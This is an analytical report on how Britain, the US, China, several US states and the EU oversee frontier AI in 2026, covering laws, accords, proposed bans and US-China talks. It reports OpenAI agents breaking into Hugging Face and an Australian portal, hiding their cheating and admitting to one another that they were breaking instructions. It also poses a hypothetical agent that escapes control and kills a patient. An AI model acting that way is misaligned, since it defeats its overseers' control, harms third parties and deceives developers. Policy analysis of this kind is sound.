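In late November hackers forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the attack indicated that the hackers had used AI tools. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Investigators had not yet identified the attackers, and speed is fairly weak evidence of AI use because skilled hackers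 with ordinary automated tools also work fast.

### AISI's letter

Burnham gave his evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The day before, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, had sent him the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which he asked them to publish.

Its main warning, as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026), is that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm. The two directors believe this but "remain highly uncertain". They say more definitely that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up the work, and that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

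The second point means that a developer who says the techniques will work is guessing, because the evidence is missing. It doesn't imply that the techniques will fail.

The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. These figures measure the quantity of work, not its value. The agents' work in September would have cost about twice what OpenAI paid its researchers, excluding shares, at the prices it charges customers. Anthropic, which also shared data with AISI, has not yet recorded any case of AI developing a new model without human involvement.

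De Zoete and Burnikell also explain why automating only part of the research could be dangerous. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. Any mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models, which will do even more of the work. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some.

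The letter also gives reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures are the developers' own estimates. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, adds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

De Zoete and Burnikell's most important point for ministers is probably that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for proof will have little time left to act. Their claim is plausible because much of the relevant data stays inside AI companies.

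### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham told MPs that the world was "at the tipping point" and that people must always keep control of AI. He proposed four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
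3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail for much more capable systems, according to Burnham's own institute. A government could write the second and third into law without any scientific advance, but Burnham instead wants other countries to agree to them in a G20 "Manchester Compact" next year. He asked the companies to be transparent in the meantime. AISI will first publish draft standards, which will also be voluntary, on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk.

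He also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair. British Cabinet committees can make decisions that bind every department, so AI will no longer be mainly one ministry's concern. The committee has no new powers over companies. The autumn Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but this has to cover cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of frontier AI.

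On the day Burnham gave evidence, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would voluntarily delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### The United States drops its rules and then asks for tests

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than anything Britain had done. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share their safety test results. In November 2023 the government set up a US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department, according to the campaign group ControlAI.

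Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the duty to report. His administration saw such rules as an obstacle to American companies. It kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year.

The White House had been firmly against regulation but began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The announcement alarmed some federal officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. A test result changed the government's policy, probably because the result concerned national security rather than a hypothetical future system.

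By late May the White House had a draft order ready to sign and had invited executives to the Oval Office. It cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

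He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure how well AI models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model before they release it. The final order allows up to 30 days for this, down from up to 90 in the draft.

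A month is not long for this work. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which would have fitted into 90 days but not 30, though they were answering a different question. A period of "up to" 30 days could also be as short as one day. In the draft that Lennett quotes, the period ends when a company gives the model to other trusted partners, but Prairie Public reports that it ends with the public release, which may come weeks later.

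The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubted that the scheme was really voluntary, and a company that sells to the Pentagon may well find it hard to refuse the NSA. Thierer also thought officials could use the scheme to control other parts of AI development, including content.

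Outsiders have little chance of finding out who is right. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its framework for evaluating frontier models in August but did not publish it. There is a reasonable case for keeping hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model on published ones, but that doesn't apply to the rules for how agencies and companies deal with each other.

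### The White House Accord

The June order mainly concerned the period before a release, but the summer's break-ins happened during the companies' own tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also covers training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

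1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

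It makes sense for each layer to check the one before it. The second layer should find weaknesses like the one in OpenAI's monitoring system, which failed to notice a break-in in July. But the companies do not commit to any deadlines. The Accord sets no penalties and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

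METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report would probably satisfy the third layer, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it, and a review by a much friendlier auditor might satisfy it too.

The signatories disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, argues that every signatory already had all four layers and that the Accord asks for less than some had publicly demanded that month. Amodei, for instance, had called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators working inside the companies. This is fairly good evidence that the White House, rather than the whole industry, wanted such light terms.

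The newsletter also suggests this may be regulatory capture, with the companies turning their own practices into law. The Accord leaves that possibility open. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes this line: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, disclosed that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had contained their agents and what they had told the public. AI Central reports that the commission plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. The investigation could still produce more evidence than the Accord does, because the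 commission can demand answers.

### The budgets of the two testing bodies

The American testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026). That is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would therefore be around $80 million.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because the NSA and other agencies now do part of the American testing from their own budgets. But much of that work is secret. AISI publishes many of its results, and researchers and journalists in other countries, including the United States, rely on them. Trump has little interest in building up anything similar. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

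### China

China was the first of the three to make binding rules for generative AI. In its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public any service that could influence public opinion. The measures mainly govern content, which must uphold "core socialist values". They do not apply to systems that companies develop or use without offering them to the public.

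Catastrophic risk appeared later in China's official documents. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which mentions the possibility that AI could one day try to take control from people. The government had planned a general AI law, but dropped it from its legislative plan in 2025.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The life-cycle scope may be the most important part, because the 2023 measures apply when a service reaches the public, whereas the new standards could also cover training and internal testing. The standards' effect will depend heavily on how they treat models with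 public weights.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning in an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

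An essay in *Qiushi* does not bind any ministry, but the party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials, so the editors probably did not print such a claim carelessly. It is less clear why the language changed. One likely reason is the American break-ins of the summer, which were the most prominent cases of models escaping human constraints. Another is diplomacy, since the essay is about global governance and appeared in the month when Xi Jinping and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen. Both explanations could be true, and either would make it easier for Chinese regulators to ask more of companies.

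### If a company refuses

| Government | What it asks of companies | Who checks | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Access for tests; openness about risks and incidents | AISI | No penalty; AISI goes without the model |
| United States | Up to 30 days' access before release; the Accord's four layers | The NSA and other agencies; auditors the Accord leaves unspecified | No penalty under the order or the Accord |
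| China | A security assessment for services that could influence public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration | Regulators can order it to suspend the service |

Of the three governments, only China's can stop a company from offering a model to the public if the company has skipped a national check. Officials designed that check to control what chatbots say, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking. The British and American tests are better aimed at catastrophic risks, but companies can decline them. A California state law does bind the largest American developers.

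Companies often cooperate anyway. AISI's experts may find weaknesses that a company has missed, and a company that refuses may have to explain why to journalists and customers. These incentives are weakest when a company is in a hurry or expects bad results, which is when a test would be most useful.

A company could train a model that is excellent at AI research and use it only internally for six months to build the next one. In Britain, AISI could ask for access, but the company could refuse. In the United States, the June order's 30 days might never begin, because the company plans no release, and the Accord would let the company choose its own auditor. In China, the 2023 measures would not apply until the company offered the model to the public, and by then the next model might already exist.

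## What does the law require, and what more do voters and legislators want?

A company that keeps a powerful model for internal use can avoid most national checks. California's SB 53, however, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers make these assessments themselves and may propose a different schedule, so the summaries cover only the risks they have looked for.

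New York passed its RAISE Act at the end of 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both copy California's definition of a catastrophe almost word for word. The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harms and allows much larger fines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
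|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; summarise internal risks for the state; protect whistleblowers | The same, plus registration, but without the whistleblower rules | The same as California, plus registration | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
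| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm |
| Audit | None | None | Independent, every year | No annual audit, but regulators can test a model themselves |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
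| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not delay the duties in the last column. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. High-risk is a separate legal category that includes software that sorts job applications. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

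The EU's deadlines come from its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

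### Companies write their own safety rules

The three state laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework and allow the state to fine it for breaking its own promises. They list the subjects a framework must cover but set no minimum standard. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because one that promises to stop training whenever its monitoring fails could be fined for continuing, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" is unlikely to be fined. A bill before a New York State Senate committee would have a state office set minimum standards for the frameworks.

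From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to check this. A developer may not have a financial interest in its auditor or make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules are considerably stricter than the White House Accord, which leaves the choice of auditor and standards open. But the auditor judges only whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer with a poor framework could pass.

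An earlier draft of SB 53 also included annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also cut its penalties. Its original bill allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

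The computing-power thresholds may also become outdated. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the state laws would not treat its model as a frontier model. The EU's lower threshold may cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and suggested that the European Commission raise the threshold or add tests of what models can do.

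Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them. Congress could still replace it, and a federal executive order has sought to limit state AI laws. Illinois would let a company comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law also required independent audits.

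### A serious incident in February 2027

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue sells its models in Europe and all three states, and has signed the EU's Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its staff learn that one of its AI agents has escaped their control, broken into a German hospital's network and switched off equipment, and that a patient has died. The hospital restores its systems by that evening.

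The state laws count a loss of control that causes death as a "critical safety incident", wherever it happens. The Code has four deadlines, depending on the harm. The two-day limit, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, probably doesn't apply because the hospital recovered. The five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach does apply, and expires before the ten-day limit for a death.

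| Jurisdiction | Whom the company must tell | By when | Maximum penalty for a first failure to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 February | $1 million |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on 4 February | $1 million |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, a national authority | 6 February | $600 million (3% of turnover) |
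| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 16 February | $1 million |

If the agent is still active and could kill someone else, all three states require the company to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The states ask for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a short description. The first report to the EU must also cover the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one, analyzing the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

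A company that told nobody would risk $3 million in fines across the three states, or about 80 minutes of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 200 times as large. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost the company far more than a fine. Only a state's attorney general can sue to collect the state penalties, so the patient's family would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

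Smaller frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents too, but the state penalties for staying silent apply only to large ones.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

Nobody was killed or injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so most of California's definition of a critical safety incident would not apply. The California Assembly analysis notes that legislators had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause harm. One category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the models tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. There is a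 reasonable argument that the breach qualified, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than deception, but a company's lawyers could just as easily argue that it did not.

The EU's Code is clearer because it lists cyberattacks among the breaches a company must report within five days. But most of the activity in July came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it is uncertain whether the Act's duties apply to a model that is not on the European market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet.

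The AI Office has since begun using its powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety, security and independent testing. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are inadequate, the office can test the models itself. The answers should show whether companies take the five-day deadline seriously.

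The state laws are weakest on near-misses. If small failures give early warning of large ones, a law that requires reports only after a death gives regulators that evidence late. California, New York and Illinois also exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, so outside researchers will learn little from the incidents that companies do report.

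### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Some legislators want to prohibit the most dangerous systems. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which it defines by a system's power to defeat public authorities. It would also create powers to monitor and restrict less capable systems that might lead to superintelligence, and commit Britain to seek an international agreement.

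The American proposal came five days earlier, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

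The American bill would go further than the British one by also pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the penalties would be similar to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

Neither bill has much chance of becoming law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government would not back Sobel's bill, although it was exploring narrower measures on national security. His is a private member's bill, and Parliament rarely has time to pass those, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Both sponsors of the US bill sat with the party that was in the minority in both houses of Congress.

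### Can a law define superintelligence?

The first American definition is very broad. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people, but this bill would also cover a system that only equals them. The summary does not specify whether the system is compared with an average person or the best expert. Today's leading models already outperform most people at mathematics, programming and many questions about biology, so a court might decide that the ban covers products already on sale.

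Definitions based on the power to defeat a government are much narrower. They would allow a system that excels at designing medicines but could not overthrow a government. However, nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat the police and the army. Regulators would have to infer it from lesser skills, such as hacking and deceiving supervisors, which is presumably why the British bill also restricts the systems that come before superintelligence. But many of those skills are useful. For example, people who repair hospital networks need AI that can find weaknesses in them.

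In January 2026 the British government told the House of Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence means and whether anyone can build it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Supporters of a ban could reply that legislators often leave technical limits to a regulator. The American bill would create one, but that regulator would then make the most important decision, and companies would have strong reason to lobby it.

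Enforcement would be easier for the largest projects because they need conspicuous data centres and many specialised chips. A separate Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the federal government test advanced systems and plan for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no floor debate on it. More efficient training would make chip monitoring less effective, just as it may make the states' threshold outdated.

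A national ban also applies only within one country. Most frontier developers are American, so a British ban would prevent little by itself. ControlAI presents it as a first step towards an international agreement. An American ban would affect far more of the industry, but its critics can argue that Chinese companies would carry on developing the technology.

### The campaign in Parliament

ControlAI has had more success persuading individual politicians than changing the law. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers supported its campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune. That is under a tenth of the members of the two Houses of Parliament, and supporting a statement of concern is a much smaller commitment than voting for a ban.

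Sobel has also proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill that would give ministers an emergency "kill switch" power to shut down dangerous AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability. In PoliticsHome, Sobel encouraged the House of Lords to take up the amendment in the autumn. He conceded that such a power has limits, because a superintelligent system would be more capable than the officials trying to switch it off.

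The kill switch avoids some of the trouble with a ban, since ministers would respond to what a system had done rather than have to predict what it could do. It would help most against systems that run in known data centres, and much less against a model with public weights, which anyone can copy.

### What voters want

Opinion polls from 2025 found broad support for stricter rules. In June the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The question did not mention catastrophe, so the concerned respondents may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or fake videos.

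Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults that spring to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is better evidence than a question about feelings, because respondents had to weigh the rules against faster development. But the question combines safety with data security, so someone who cares only about privacy would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

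Campaign groups have polled the public about more advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute, which favours prohibiting superintelligence for now, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. A combined 64% thought developers should either not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never build it. In Britain, a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60% supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans, and 87% supported requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

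These groups had a stake in the answers, and most people have probably never had to think about what "superhuman AI" would include. The polls are good evidence that the public prefers caution, but much weaker evidence that it would support a particular ban, especially one that removed products people already use. All of them predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have raised concern.

Concern about AI changes votes only if people choose a candidate because of it, and none of these questions measured that. A voter can want strict rules for AI and still vote based on prices or immigration. Suppose 3% of voters decide mainly on AI, and four-fifths of them back the candidate who wants stricter rules. That candidate's margin grows by 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to win a close race but easy to miss in the results.

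The American elections of 2026 don't settle what voters want from AI law. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, lost his primary, but safety advocates made gains in the November midterms, according to NDTV Profit. Both sides spent large sums, and candidates differ in many ways besides their views on AI. A better test would show voters pairs of invented candidates who differ at random on AI, taxes and other subjects, and measure how much each position affects their choice.

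## Have countries managed to act together?

Even with voters' support, a government can enforce strict AI rules only in its own territory, while a hacker can attack a hospital from another continent. AI agents also cross borders without anyone intending it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal. The breach happened in June 2026, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

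Governments also hesitate to slow their own companies because they expect a rival to carry on. Suppose two governments each choose to be careful or to race, and each scores the outcome out of ten.

| One government's score | Its rival is careful | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 8 | 1 |
| It races | 6 | 4 |

A government that races against a careful rival scores only 6, compared with 8 if both are careful, because an accident with the winner's AI would hurt the winner too. Both governments would therefore prefer that both were careful. But a government that expects its rival to race should race as well, since 4 is better than 1. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful scores 8p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing scores 6p + 4(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.6, so a government should be careful only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will be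 careful.

An agreement can change that calculation. A written text defines "careful" for both sides, and inspections make each more confident that the other is being careful. A penalty makes racing less attractive. If sanctions took two points from a government that raced against a careful rival, the confidence needed would fall from 60% to about 43%. Any agreement on AI can therefore be judged by whether it is written down, whether anyone can check compliance and whether breaches are penalized.

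The scores are invented, and some politicians would choose different ones. In September, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in the post that dismissed any guardrail except a strong president, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. A government that scored winning at 9 or 10 would race whatever its rival did, unless it faced a large penalty.

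### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced the first joint statement. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories made only a general promise to work together to understand the risks, and left each country to choose its own policy.

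The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific commitments, but from companies. Sixteen, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each company would name the level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign their statement.

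Several companies missed the deadline and faced no penalty. The commitments still had an effect, because California, New York and the EU later wrote similar duties into law or official codes.

France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and public benefit. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government had different objections, complaining that the text was too vague about global governance and did not address national security enough.

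By the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, safety had become one theme among several. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration that is mostly about access to AI, skills and economic growth. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, nevertheless told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

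The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, as the texts included less about catastrophe. Some of that growth occurred because the hosts invited more countries, and many of the new signatories, like the African governments that Iluobe and Selvan studied, cared more about development than safety.

### Two panels of scientists

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. Nominees of more than 30 countries and of bodies such as the EU and the United Nations comment on drafts, but the roughly 100 independent experts who write the report decide what to publish. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, in time for the summits.

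The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments with opposing policies can support the same account of the evidence, though they must decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes the findings awkward for them to deny later. No government has to approve the wording of the AI report, so governments can more easily withdraw their support. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

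The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. The secretary-general chose the candidates after an open call, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

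The UN panel also has to avoid prescribing policy, and Bengio belongs to both groups. But the panel covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, leaves out military uses, and reports to an annual conference that every UN member can attend. Countries that had no part in the summits may therefore trust it more. The Safety Report's advantages are its narrower subject and its close ties to an institute that tests frontier models.

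Neither panel asks governments to do anything, so neither creates commitments that governments could break. The panels could help a future agreement by settling facts, such as which AI abilities count as dangerous, that negotiators would otherwise have to argue about.

### What Trump and Xi put in writing

An agreement between the United States and China would matter most, since their companies build most of the leading models. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the American technical experts and the Chinese political and foreign policy officials. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* says that this point took more than a year to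 negotiate, although hardly anyone would disagree with it. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump replaced Biden, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi resumed talks in Washington in September 2026 and met next in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments' statements from September largely match, while the accounts of November come mostly from what American leaders told journalists.

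| Subject | Where it appears | Written by both governments? |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for communicating about AI incidents | September statements from the White House and China's foreign ministry | Yes |
| A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November | The same two statements | Yes |
| Using "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | The White House statement | No |
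| Keeping AI always under human control | China's account of the Shenzhen talks, as Xi's own view | No |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters on 20 November | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November | No |

The September commitments are modest but real. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's promise of a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that without one, if an American company's agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have no clear way to assure Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack.

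The statements don't specify what counts as an incident or who answers at each end. Officials also can't share facts through a channel until they learn them. OpenAI's staff learned of July's breakout only from Hugging Face's announcement, and California allows 15 days to report most incidents. Officials in Washington might therefore know less about an incident than a Chinese official who called on the first day.

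The September summit did not slow either country down. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and put the American lead at a year or more. If he is right, a 30-day test before each release would use up at most a twelfth of that lead. The lead may be smaller, at least in hacking, where AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

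In November Trump spoke quite differently. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced the "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", but gave no details or timetable. A run of technology outages at home, which had already led him to replace the White House's cyber director, may have contributed to the change. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he still opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are consistent if he objects to international bodies but not to deals he makes himself.

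China's account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention guardrails, a military agreement or the dialogue due that month. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, but neither his interview nor Trump's remarks mentioned this.

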